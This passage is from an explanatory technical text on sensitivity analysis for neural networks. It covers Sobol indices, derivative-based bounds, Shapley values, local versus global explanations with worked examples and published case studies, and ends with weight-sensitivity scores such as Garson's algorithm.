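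That conclusion is wrong. Moving X3 from -0.001 to 0.001 changes Y by only 0.02, and moving it from -1 to 1 changes Y by 0.2, compared with 4 for the same move in X2. The slope is very large only in a tiny range around X3 = 0, where it grows without limit. The value at the end of the curve therefore depends on how close the nearest random case is to zero, and using eight times as many cases would typically quadruple that value. An alpha-curve is good at finding places where the output is steep, but the analyst still has to check how much the output changes there.

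Results on real data need the same check. In a network that predicts Californian house prices from the 1990 census, longitude had a higher average score than latitude, but latitude had the highest maximum of any input. Pizarroso and colleagues suggest that a small step in latitude may separate seafront blocks from the streets behind. In a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, the patient's sex had the highest score at α = 1, but two measures of irregular pitch had overtaken it by α = 4, which they suggest reflects subtypes of the disease. They tested neither explanation, and the recordings came from only 42 people, so one or two unusual patients could have caused the change in ranking.

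Pizarroso and colleagues also acknowledge that a rising curve does not show whether it comes from a nonlinear effect of one input or an interaction between several. An analyst can separate the two by splitting up the variance of the output.

### Splitting the variance

The variance of the output measures how widely the output spreads around its mean as the inputs vary. Dividing this variance among the inputs relies on a decomposition that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' based his sensitivity indices on this decomposition around 1990.

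Suppose that the inputs are independent, so that knowing one tells nothing about the others. Let E[f] be the average output over all inputs, and let E[f | x_i] be the average over all the other inputs while x_i stays fixed. The decomposition builds f from the following pieces:

f_0 = E[f]

f_i(x_i) = E[f | x_i] - f_0

f_ij(x_i, x_j) = E[f | x_i, x_j] - f_0 - f_i(x_i) - f_j(x_j)

The piece f_i is the effect of x_i on its own, and f_ij is the interaction between x_i and x_j, meaning their joint effect beyond their separate effects. The same subtraction gives pieces for three or more inputs, and all the pieces add up to f.

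Every piece except f_0 averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. For f_i this holds because the average of E[f | x_i] over x_i is f_0. For f_ij, averaging over x_j leaves E[f | x_i] - f_0 - f_i(x_i), which is zero by the definition of f_i.

It follows that the product of any two different pieces also averages to zero. Two different pieces always have some input that appears in one but not the other. Averaging over that input first turns the piece that contains it into zero and leaves the other unchanged. This step needs independence, because otherwise fixing the other inputs would change the distribution of the one being averaged. (For dependent inputs, Shapley effects offer another way to share out the variance.)

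The variance of f is the average of (f - f_0)². Multiplying out the square gives the square of each piece plus products of different pieces, and the products vanish. With V_i for the variance of f_i and V_ij for the variance of f_ij, this leaves

Var(f) = the sum of all V_i + the sum of all V_ij + ... + V_12...d

The first-order Sobol index of x_i is the share of the variance due to x_i on its own. The total Sobol index adds every interaction that involves x_i:

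S_i = V_i / Var(f) = Var(E[f | x_i]) / Var(f)

T_i = (the sum of every V whose subscript includes i) / Var(f) = E[Var(f | all inputs except x_i)] / Var(f)

The right-hand forms show that S_i is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we knew x_i, and T_i is the share that would remain, on average, if we knew every input except x_i. Analysts use first-order indices to decide which inputs matter most, and total indices to find inputs they can safely hold constant (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020, *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*).

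An input can affect the output even when its first-order index is zero. For the function (x1 - 0.5)(x2 - 0.5), with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the average over x2 is zero for any fixed x1, and the same holds with the inputs swapped, so both first-order indices are zero. All the variance comes from the interaction, so both total indices are 1. Dropping every input with a first-order index of zero would therefore remove both inputs.

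With d inputs there are 2^d - 1 shares, which is 3 for two inputs but more than a million for 20. Analysts therefore usually report only the first-order and total indices, and sometimes the indices for pairs of inputs.

### The indices of the small network

Let x1 and x2 be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let s = x1 + x2. Half the time s is above 1 and the output is 1. The rest of the time the output is s, whose probability density between 0 and 1 is also s. Hence

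E[f] = ∫ s × s ds + 1/2 = 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6

E[f²] = ∫ s² × s ds + 1/2 = 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4

Var(f) = 3/4 - (5/6)² = 1/18

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

For a fixed x1, the output falls short of 1 by 1 - x1 - x2 until x2 reaches 1 - x1, and after that it does not fall short at all. The average shortfall is (1 - x1)²/2, so

E[f | x1] = 1 - (1 - x1)²/2

Since 1 - x1 is also uniform between 0 and 1, the variance of this expression is (1/5 - 1/9)/4 = 1/45. Dividing by 1/18 gives a first-order index of 0.4 for x1, and x2 has the same index by symmetry. The remaining 0.2 comes from the interaction, so each total index is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The total indices add up to 1.2 because the interaction is counted in both.

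The interaction comes entirely from the cap. Without the cap, the function would be x1 + x2, each input would account for half the variance, and its first-order and total indices would be equal.

The pieces also add up to the output for any single case. At A = (0.9, 0.05), the output of 0.95 is the sum of the mean, 0.833, the effect of x1, 0.162, the effect of x2, -0.285, and the interaction, 0.240. The interaction is positive because one input is high and the other low, so the cap doesn't cut off any of their sum.

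### Estimating the indices

Analysts estimate these integrals from random samples because nobody can work them out by hand for a real network. They draw two tables, P and Q, each with N rows and one column per input. For each input x_i, they build another table, P_i, by copying P and replacing column i with Q's column i. They then run the network on every row of every table.

For example, if one row of P is (0.9, 0.05) and the corresponding row of Q is (0.2, 0.6), then the row of P_1 is (0.2, 0.05) and that of P_2 is (0.9, 0.6). The small network's outputs for these rows are 0.95 for P, 0.8 for Q, 0.25 for P_1 and 1 for P_2. Only x1 differs between the rows of P and P_1, so the drop of 0.7 is due to x1, either alone or in combination with x2's fixed value of 0.05.

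The Jansen estimator of the total index averages the squares of such changes over all the rows:

T_i ≈ (1/(2N)) × the sum of (f(P) - f(P_i))² / Var(f)

The 2 appears because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. In the small network, half the mean squared change converges to 1/30 for each input, and dividing by 1/18 gives 0.6.

The same runs also give the first-order index. Q and P_i share only the value of x_i, so the more alike their outputs are, the more x_i determines by itself:

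S_i ≈ 1 - (1/(2N)) × the sum of (f(Q) - f(P_i))² / Var(f)

The d + 2 tables have N rows each, so computing the indices for all d inputs takes N(d + 2) runs. With 8 inputs and N = 1,000, that is 10,000 runs. Adding indices for pairs of inputs usually raises the total to N(2d + 2) runs.

Statisticians have proposed many formulas for estimating the total index. Puy and colleagues compared eight of them. To avoid favouring any one, they randomised the test conditions, including the function, its number of inputs (3 to 100), their distributions and the number of runs (10 to 1,000). Jansen's formula was among the most accurate both for ranking the inputs and for estimating the indices. The estimates still contain random error. A total index can never be smaller than the first-order index for the same input, but *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) shows that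 a commonly used pair of estimators can give values that break this rule.

### A bound from derivatives

Averaged derivatives are much cheaper than Sobol indices, and a theorem connects the two. Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, work with the mean squared derivative,

v_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i)²]

which is the square of the NeuralSens score, taken over a stated distribution. For independent inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1, they proved that

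T_i ≤ v_i / (π² Var(f))

The proof fixes every input except x_i, which leaves a function of one variable. The Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of such a function on the interval from 0 to 1 by 1/π² times its mean squared slope. Intuitively, a function's values cannot vary widely unless it is steep somewhere. Averaging both sides over the other inputs gives T_i × Var(f) ≤ v_i/π².

In the small network, the derivative for each input is 1 in half the square and 0 in the other half, so v_i = 1/2. The bound is (1/2) × 18/π², or about 0.91, which is correct but loose, since the true total index is 0.6. Duan and Ökten (2023) note in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability* that if the function is linear in each input, T_i equals v_i/(12 Var(f)) exactly. That formula would give the wrong value for the small network, 0.75, because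 the cap makes the function nonlinear in each input.

*Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extended the inequality from uniform and normal inputs to a much wider class of distributions, each with its own constant. With the right constant, the bound can equal the total index. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) gives a function of two normally distributed inputs for which both are 1/2.

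Estimating every v_i takes N forward and backward passes, regardless of the number of inputs. Kucherenko, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Monte Carlo evaluation of derivative-based global sensitivity measures* that computing these scores took many orders of magnitude less time than computing Sobol indices.

Because the inequality gives only an upper bound, a small v_i proves that an input accounts for little of the variance and the analyst can hold it constant, but a large v_i does not show whether the input's share is large. For example, the function x1 + 0.05 sin(20π x2) is linear in x1 and has shallow, rapid ripples in x2. The ripples account for only 1.5% of the variance, but v_2 is about 4.9 while v_1 is 1, so ranking the inputs by mean squared derivative would put x2 first. The upper bound on x2's index is 5.9, which is useless because the index cannot exceed 1. The cube-root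 input X3 is a more extreme case, since it accounts for about 0.13% of the variance although its mean squared derivative is in theory infinite.

A sensible procedure is therefore to use derivatives to eliminate the inputs that clearly do not matter and then estimate Sobol indices for the rest.

### Dropping inputs from a diabetes network

Miao and Matveev, who also measured the sensitivity of VGG-16 to single pixels, computed Sobol indices for a much smaller network. It has one hidden layer of ten units and predicts whether a patient has diabetes from eight inputs: number of pregnancies, glucose, blood pressure, skin thickness, insulin, body mass index, a score for family history, and age. They trained it on 500 patients, and it correctly classified 82.5% of the 200 test patients.

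Estimates of the first-order, pairwise and total indices settled gradually as the sample size grew from 128 to 65,536. At the largest size, the sampling design for pairwise indices takes about 1.18 million runs, which is feasible only because the network is tiny. Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices for the output. Blood pressure and insulin also had a large influence in the hidden layer, but their influence was weaker at the output.

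Miao and Matveev then tested the ranking by training new networks on only four of the eight inputs. Accuracy was about 80% with glucose, body mass index, age and insulin, and about 69% with the other four.

The gap between 80% and 69% is good evidence that the indices separated useful inputs from less useful ones. The data appear to come from a well-known public collection in which about 65% of the patients do not have diabetes, so a program that always answered "no" would do almost as well as the 69%. However, the experiment cannot establish that dropping four inputs does not reduce accuracy. The fall from 82.5% to 80% is a difference of five patients out of 200, which is too small to distinguish a real loss from chance. Miao and Matveev also report only two of the 70 ways to choose four inputs out of eight, so another set might do better.

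The new networks had also learned to predict without the missing inputs. The indices describe the original network, but they do not show how well it would perform with four of its inputs held constant. This matters when the purpose is to explain an existing network rather than to design one with fewer inputs. The indices also assume that the inputs are independent, which age and number of pregnancies clearly are not.

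### Image augmentations acting together

An analyst studying an image classifier can avoid the problem of dependent inputs by choosing different inputs. In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) treated augmentations (deliberate alterations to an image, such as rotation or blurring) as the inputs instead of pixels. They set the strength of each augmentation themselves, so they could make the inputs independent.

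They applied two sets of augmentations to photographs from ImageNet. The first set erased a rectangle, sharpened the image, shifted it, turned it grey and blurred it. The second changed its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, flipped it, rotated it and blurred an oval region. Three further inputs were the class of the photograph, whether it came from the training or the validation data, and the order of the augmentations. This made 8 inputs for the first set and 10 for the second.

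The outputs were the activations of units throughout three older image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. AlexNet alone had 205,672 such units. Analyzing this many units is feasible because the same altered photographs serve for all of them, so the number of runs depends on the number of inputs, not outputs. For AlexNet and ResNet18, computing the indices took 2.36 million photographs for one set of augmentations and 2.88 million for the other.

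In all three networks, the first-order index of the class rose with depth while the shares of the augmentations tended to fall. A classifier that learns to ignore irrelevant changes should show this pattern. But some units in deep layers still responded strongly to a particular augmentation. For example, one deep unit in AlexNet was sensitive to greyscale.

The order of the augmentations had a low first-order index but a high total index, which shows why it is useful to compute both. Changing the order has little effect on average, but it alters the effect of the other augmentations. For example, erasing a rectangle and then rotating the image leaves a tilted gap, while rotating first leaves an upright one.

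Sobol indices are shares of variance, so a unit can have a high index for an augmentation even when its total variance is negligible. Kharyuk and colleagues found no connection between the units most sensitive to one augmentation and those with the largest overall variance. Anyone who uses the indices to find unstable parts of a network should also look at the total variance.

The indices also do not measure harm to accuracy. Kharyuk and colleagues measured this separately by applying one augmentation at a time. AlexNet classified 56.3% of the original validation photographs correctly, but 34.0% in greyscale and 33.9% after a change of hue. Flipping the photographs barely changed its accuracy, which was 56.2%. ResNet18's accuracy fell less, from 69.7% to 55.9% in greyscale and 55.3% with altered hues.

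Kharyuk and colleagues tested whether the indices were meaningful by altering activations inside the networks and observing how the predictions changed. The result was clearest for erasing. In AlexNet's final layer, the three classes with the highest first-order indices for erasing were "screen", "television" and "monitor", all objects that resemble a filled rectangle. When the researchers erased parts of photographs and amplified the activations in earlier layers that were most sensitive to erasing, AlexNet's top five predictions shifted towards the five classes with the highest indices. The average overlap between the two lists reached 0.14, on a scale where one shared class out of five gives 0.11. For every other augmentation in AlexNet, the overlap stayed below 0.01.

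This supports the indices in one case, but the effect is small. Erasing alone accounted for only 6% of the variance in the "screen" score, and most other combinations of network and augmentation showed hardly any overlap. Kharyuk and colleagues offer explanations for many other sensitive classes, such as that cliff dwellings look much the same when flipped, but they chose them after seeing the results.

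### Why cost rules out raw pixels

Miao and Matveev consider it practically impossible to compute Sobol indices for the pixels of a large image classifier. Even the small colour images they used for VGG-16, at 32 by 32 pixels, have 3,072 inputs. With N = 65,536, as in the diabetes study, computing the indices would take about 201 million runs. At 1,000 images per second, that would take a little over two days, which is slow but possible.

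Accuracy is the greater difficulty. First-order indices add up to at most 1, so with 3,072 inputs their average is at most 0.0003. The random error in the estimates is on the order of 1/√N, or about 0.004 here, which is more than ten times the average index. Reducing the error to the size of the average index would take about 9.4 million rows and 29 billion runs, or eleven months at the same speed. If the inputs are roughly equally important, N must grow with the square of the number of inputs, and the number of runs with the cube. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs, so it would need more than 100,000 times as many runs.

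Total indices are easier to estimate with Jansen's formula. If a pixel hardly matters, every squared change in the sum is close to zero, and so is the error. This may explain a result from Sadeghi and Matwin, who studied a network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. They ranked the pixels by several global methods and measured how well the digits could be classified from only the highest-ranked ones. The total Sobol index was among the best methods with a sample size of only 300, and μ* and σ from the Morris method did as well with 50. The mean squared derivative gave inconsistent results even with 1,000, as one might expect, since shallow ripples can inflate it. However, the digits are in the centre of these images, so part of the task is just to recognise that the edges are blank.

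Another approach replaces the network with a surrogate, an approximation that takes less computation to run. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) fits a polynomial to the classifier's outputs and calculates the Sobol indices directly from its coefficients. *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) likewise presents surrogates as a way to avoid the heavy computation that the indices require. These indices describe the surrogate, so their accuracy for the network depends on how closely the surrogate fits it.

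Sometimes an analyst cannot choose the inputs and has only a record of past inputs and outputs. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) addresses this case for analog neural networks, which compute with physical quantities instead of digital numbers. Its method groups samples with similar values of x_i and estimates the first-order index from those groups, without the tables P, Q and P_i. The method does not yet cover interactions, which are likely to be important in these networks.

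The most practical remedy for images is to use fewer inputs, as the augmentation study did. Treating patches rather than pixels as the inputs also makes it possible to compute Sobol indices for a single photograph. With 196 patches and N = 1,000, computing the indices takes 198,000 runs, compared with about 150 million if each colour value in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a separate input.

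## What "local" and "global" mean, and when they disagree

Researchers use "local" and "global" to draw three separate distinctions, so a method can be local by one definition and global by another. For example, computing Sobol indices for the patches of a single photograph applies a global measure to one case.

### Three distinctions

Scholbeck and colleagues explain that a local sensitivity analysis investigates a single point in the input space and treats the inputs as fixed numbers. A global analysis varies the inputs together and treats them as random variables, so the output is also random. They also note that global analysis has no unique definition. The Morris method, averaged derivatives and Sobol indices are all global, but they can rank the same inputs differently.

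Interpretability researchers usually use "local" for one prediction and "global" for the whole model. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a local explanation as one that clarifies why a model made a specific prediction, and a global explanation as one that describes the model's general behaviour across a dataset. This normally matches the usage in sensitivity analysis, since a dataset is a sample from a distribution. The two usages disagree when the distribution consists of altered versions of one case, such as a thousand masked copies of the same photograph.

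Ancona and colleagues distinguish local from global scores by the size of the change to the input. A local score describes the effect of infinitesimally small changes around the actual input, while a global score describes the effect of an input relative to a baseline. By this definition, the gradient is local, but a score from covering one pixel of one photograph is global. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, adopt this usage, acknowledge that it differs from another in the literature, and recommend comparing the two kinds of score separately.

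Yeh and colleagues also give a formula that shows why the size of the change matters. The analyst chooses a distribution of changes I to the input x, then looks for the scores R that best predict their effects, by minimising the average of

(I_1 R_1 + ... + I_d R_d - [f(x) - f(x - I)])²

If each change is a tiny step in one input, the best scores R_i are the components of the gradient. If each change sets one input to zero, the best R_i multiplied by x_i is the occlusion score. For example, the small network f = min(1, x1 + x2) is at its cap for the input (0.5, 0.8), so the best score for a tiny step in x1 is 0. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.8, so the best score for that change is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Each score is exact for the change it measures, so neither is an approximation of the other.

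Here "local" and "global" have their meaning from sensitivity analysis, which corresponds to the second column of this table.

| Method | Point or distribution | Prediction or model | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for one photograph | one point | one prediction | infinitesimal |
| Occlusion of one photograph | one point | one prediction | finite |
| Mean squared derivative over a dataset | distribution | whole model | infinitesimal |
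| Sobol indices over a dataset | distribution | whole model | finite |
| Sobol indices over masked copies of one photograph | distribution | one prediction | finite |

### Two investments

Ancona and colleagues illustrate their distinction with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

C = 1.05 x1 + 10 x2

The derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 are 1.05 and 10, so an investor with a dollar to spare should put it into x2. If the investor has already put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, then with zero as the baseline, x1 contributes $105,000 to the final capital and x2 contributes $10,000, for a total of $115,000. (Ancona and colleagues print the second contribution as $1,000, but this must be a slip, because their total is correct.) So x1 contributes more to the final capital, even though x2 has the larger derivative.

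The two rankings are opposite here even though the model is linear, the only case in which Ancona and colleagues write that the two kinds of score converge. In a linear model, each contribution is the derivative multiplied by the amount invested, so the rankings can differ whenever the amounts do.

Both calculations concern one investor, so neither is global in the sense used in sensitivity analysis. A global analysis needs a range for each investment. If x_i varies uniformly over a range of width r_i, its variance is r_i²/12. When the two investments are independent, each one's share of the variance of C is proportional to the square of the product of its coefficient and r_i.

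| Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Share of variance due to x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100,000 | 0 to 1,000 | 99.1% |
| 0 to 100,000 | 0 to 100,000 | 1.1% |
| 99,500 to 100,500 | 0 to 1,000 | 1.1% |

The model is the same in every row, so a global ranking depends on the ranges chosen. The last row could describe a group of investors who have all put about $100,000 into x1. That investment supplies more than 90% of each person's final capital, but it hardly varies from person to person, so it explains almost none of the differences in their final capital. Squaring also exaggerates the gap in the first row, where a ratio of 10.5 to 1 between the largest possible contributions becomes 110 to 1 between the shares of variance.

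Analysts should therefore choose the ranges to suit the question and report them with the ranking. A fund manager comparing existing customers would use the amounts those customers have invested. Someone deciding where to put $100,000 would let both investments vary over the full amount and find that x2 matters far more.

### Sobol indices for one photograph

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, chose a distribution that surrounds a single image. They divide a photograph into a grid of 11 by 11 regions and draw a random number m between 0 and 1 for each region. These 121 numbers form a mask. Each pixel then becomes

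m × (its original value) + (1 - m) × (a neutral value, such as black)

A region with m = 1 stays unchanged, a region with m = 0 disappears, and a region with m in between partly fades. The sensitivity analysis uses the 121 mask values as inputs rather than the pixels. As in the augmentation study, the analyst draws the inputs independently, so the variance decomposition is valid.

Fel and colleagues use Jansen's estimator with N = 32 rows per table, so one photograph takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 forward passes. They draw the masks from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the possible masks more evenly than independent random draws. They scale the regions' total Sobol indices up to the size of the photograph to make a heat map. Like occlusion, the method needs only the network's outputs.

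In the small network, the masks multiply the two inputs by m1 and m2. At B = (1, 1), the masked output is min(1, m1 + m2), the same function of two uniform variables as before, so each input again has a first-order index of 0.4 and a total index of 0.6. The gradient and occlusion both score each input zero at B, so masking detects an influence that those methods miss. At A = (0.9, 0.05), the sum of the masked inputs never reaches the cap, so the output is 0.9 m1 + 0.05 m2, and x1 accounts for 99.7% of the variance.

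Variance has no sign, however, so a high index doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the score. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, fading the cat may raise the "dog" score, and the cat's region then gets a high index. Fel and colleagues offer a signed version, which multiplies each total index by the sign of the region's occlusion score. This can undo the method's advantage. At B, for example, the occlusion scores are zero, so the signed indices are zero too.

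The signed version helped somewhat on photographs that often contain several objects. Fel and colleagues checked how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box drawn around the target object. They tested two networks on two datasets, and the signed version did better than the unsigned version in three of the four combinations. On ImageNet photographs, which usually show one main object, the signed version did worse in deletion tests.

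Those deletion tests used 2,000 photographs and four image classifiers that are now old. The scores below measure how much of the prediction remains after deletion, so lower is better. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input.

| Ranking | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
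| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Saliency map | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |

The Sobol method's lead over integrated gradients on ResNet50V2 is tiny, and integrated gradients did better on the other three networks. The Sobol method did better against methods that need only the network's outputs. On every network, it beat RISE, which hides regions completely or not at all, using about half as many forward passes. Occlusion did worse than a random order. Redundancy could make occlusion's ranking uninformative but would not obviously make it worse than chance, so the patches may have been poorly chosen.

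Fel and colleagues also tested how quickly the heat maps converge. They compared each method's map after 1,000 forward passes with its own map after 10,000, so the test measures speed of convergence and not correctness. The rank correlation was 0.8 for the Sobol method and 0.65 for RISE. With only 492 passes, the Sobol method's deletion score on ResNet50V2 worsened from 0.121 to 0.151, but it was still better than a saliency map's.

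The method did less well on text. A word cannot be partly masked, so Fel and colleagues kept a word if its mask value was above 0.5 and deleted it otherwise. They then ran a deletion test on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, removing up to 20 words from each. For BERT, an early language model, the scores were 0.531 for occlusion, 0.598 for the signed Sobol method, 0.662 for the unsigned Sobol method, 0.684 for saliency maps and 0.689 for integrated gradients.

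Fel and colleagues blame the masks, which delete half the words on average and so often remove the ones that support the prediction. When they lowered the threshold to 0.05, which removed only about one word in twenty, the score improved to 0.527, about the same as occlusion's. As in the investment example, a different distribution gave a different ranking for the same model. When half the words are missing, the indices describe how BERT responds to fragments. At the lower threshold, most of the masked reviews are close to the original, so the global measure behaves much like a local one.

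Other researchers have since used the method. For example, *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025) applies it with blurring instead of fading. The method's lead inventor, Fel, became more sceptical of heat maps in general. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), he reports that heat maps helped users identify biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones. One possible reason he gives is that a heat map shows where the important information is in an image, but not what the network detects there.

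### The Shapley value

The Sobol method turns a global measure into an explanation of one prediction by changing the input distribution. The Shapley value can be local or global, depending on the quantity it divides among the inputs.

Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. In a neural network the players are the inputs. The analyst defines a value v(S) for every group of inputs S, with v = 0 for the empty group. Imagine the inputs joining the group one at a time in a random order, each receiving the change in v that it causes on joining. The Shapley value of an input is its average receipt over all possible orders. For n inputs, this is

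Sh_i = (1/n) × the sum of (v(S with i) - v(S)) / C(n - 1, |S|), over all groups S without i

where |S| is the number of inputs in S and C(n - 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size that exclude i.

This is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the value of the full group. Two inputs that always make the same difference receive the same share. An input that never makes a difference receives nothing. If one game's values are the sums of the values in two other games, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two games.

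Averaging over the orders in which inputs are added matters when inputs interact. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) tests a language model that judges whether film reviews are positive on the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On its own, the word "but" lowered the model's score. Its Shapley value was still positive, because it raised the score in combination with "bad" and with "enjoyable".

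Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, arrange the possible choices of v from local to global. Four of them are:

- the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values, minus the output at the baseline;
- the average output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest vary randomly, minus the overall average output;
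- the square of that difference;
- the variance of E[f | x_S], the average output for given values of the inputs in S.

The small network shows how much the choice matters. The baseline is (0, 0), and the random inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each cell gives the Shapley values of x1 and x2.

| What the inputs share | A = (0.9, 0.05) | B = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output minus baseline output | 0.9 and 0.05 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
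| Output minus average output | 0.281 and -0.165 | 0.083 and 0.083 |
| Square of that difference | -0.021 and 0.034 | 0.014 and 0.014 |
| Variance of the output | 0.028 and 0.028 | 0.028 and 0.028 |

At B, the first input added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each input comes first in half the orders, so each receives 0.5. At A, x2 contributes a little when the comparison is with zero, but its share is negative when the comparison is with the average output, because 0.05 is an unusually low value.

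The last row is the same for every case because it describes the whole input distribution. The output's variance is 1/18, and each input receives half of it. This share, 0.5, lies between the first-order index of 0.4 and the total index of 0.6 because the Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the inputs. Statisticians call these variance-based shares Shapley effects.

The bottom two rows are connected exactly, since each global share is the average of the shares for individual cases. Mase and colleagues proved this in 2020. For any group S, averaging the squared difference over all cases gives the variance of E[f | x_S]. The Shapley formula only adds, subtracts and multiplies by fixed numbers, so averaging the values of v and then computing the shares gives the same result as computing the shares for each case and then averaging them.

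Besides variance, Fumagalli and colleagues consider another global quantity that can be divided among the inputs, the reduction in the model's average loss. The two can disagree if a network has fitted a meaningless input. That input changes the predictions, so it receives a share of the variance, but it doesn't make them more accurate on new data.

### One case or an average

The main argument for global measures is that one point may not be typical. Higgs and colleagues demonstrate this with the Lorenz-63 system, three equations derived from a simplified model of convection. Its states trace a shape like a butterfly. Small changes to a starting point inside one wing usually have only minor effects on the forecast, but near the centre they can send it along a very different path. An analyst who computed derivatives only inside a wing would think the forecasts were much more stable than they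 are.

Higgs and colleagues trained a neural network to predict this system and compared its relevance scores with scores calculated from the equations. The two sets of scores could differ most where the network's forecasts were best. An accurate prediction at a point therefore does not guarantee that the scores there reflect the real system.

Conversely, an average may not describe a particular input. In the small network, the derivative with respect to x1 averages 0.5, but at any single input it is either 0 or 1. Someone refused a loan wants to know what counted in that decision, and an average over the bank's other customers might not include anyone in a similar position.

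These arguments apply to different purposes, so they do not really conflict. Someone deciding which inputs to stop collecting needs a global measure, while someone explaining a decision needs a local one. The harder problem is that you cannot tell from a single score of either kind whether it is representative. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore recommend computing the scores for many individual cases and looking at how they vary before averaging them, an intermediate approach they call "glocal".

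They applied it to a network with one hidden layer of ten units, which predicts medical insurance premiums from ten features, such as age, weight, chronic diseases and organ transplants. The dataset covers 986 people. The network explained 80% of the variation in premiums on the quarter of the data kept for testing.

Borgonovo and colleagues first compared the people with the lowest and highest premiums at each age. They divided the difference between the two predictions among the nine features other than age. Above the age of 30, having had a transplant was the largest cause of the difference, and above 50, weight came second. A policyholder can use this kind of comparison to see which factors raised the price and whether any of them, such as weight, can be changed.

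They then compared each policyholder with an average one. Age lowered the premium for people under 30 and raised it for people over 50. But the average policyholder is an awkward baseline because the average of a yes-or-no feature is a fraction. The network therefore computes a premium for someone who has had a fraction of a transplant, which is true of no one in the data.

Finally, Borgonovo and colleagues averaged the scores for the squared difference to obtain Shapley effects. Age was the most important feature over the whole dataset, but transplants were for people aged 30 to 40. One likely reason is that age lowers premiums for younger people and raises them for older people, so it moves premiums for people in their thirties little from the average. The overall ranking is correct for the portfolio, but it would mislead a 35-year-old who wanted to know why their premium was so high.

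The local and global analyses also gave opposite signs for the interaction between age and number of operations. Compared with the average policyholder, people over 50 who had had at least two operations paid more than the separate effects of age and surgery would suggest, so the local interaction was positive. The global, variance-based interaction was strongly negative, which Borgonovo and colleagues interpret as redundancy, meaning that the two features provide much the same information about premiums. Both results can be true because the local analysis measures how the features combine to set a price, while the global analysis measures how much information each feature adds to the other.

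Looking at individual scores first also avoids an arbitrary choice about how to combine them. Analysts often make a global ranking by averaging the absolute values of local Shapley values. Borgonovo and colleagues point out that the largest value or the 95th percentile would be just as defensible, and they advise checking any such ranking against a measure designed for the whole dataset. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because calculating Shapley values exactly requires a value for every possible group of inputs. The ten insurance features form 1,024 groups, and each added feature doubles that number.

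## Sensitivity to weights

An analyst can change a network's weights in the same ways as its inputs, by adjusting them slightly, adding noise or setting them to zero. Researchers first did this because, around 1990, engineers expected to build neural networks into chips, where the weights would be imprecise and some connections would fail. Many believed that networks would tolerate these faults because they spread information over many weights. Dzwonczyk (1991), in *Quantitative Failure Models of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, complained that the support for this belief was only qualitative.

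Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990), in *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, studied layered networks of Adalines, simple units that take inputs of +1 or -1 and output the sign of their weighted sum. They derived an approximate formula for the probability that an error in the weights makes an output wrong. This probability rises with the percentage change in the weights and with the number of layers. It hardly depends on the number of units per layer or weights per unit, as long as both are about 100 or more.

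A rough geometric argument explains why. The weights of an Adaline form a vector, and the output depends on which side of a plane perpendicular to that vector the input lies. When a unit has many weights, a random error is nearly perpendicular to the vector. An error 10% as long as the vector therefore turns it by about 0.1 radians, however many weights there are. Inputs between the old plane and the new one change sides, and these make up about 0.1/π, or 3%, of all inputs. The wrong outputs feed into the next layer. By the same reasoning, in a network with random weights, about 12% of outputs are wrong after two layers and 23% after three.

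### Scores from the sizes of the weights

Other researchers tried to read the importance of inputs directly from the weights, without changing anything. In a network with one hidden layer, let w_ji be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v_j the weight from that unit to the output. Garson's algorithm, in the form that *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses, first works out each input's share of the absolute weights entering a hidden unit. It multiplies this share by the absolute value of v_j and adds the results over all hidden units:

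G_i = the sum over j of (|w_ji| / the sum over k of |w_jk|) × |v_j|

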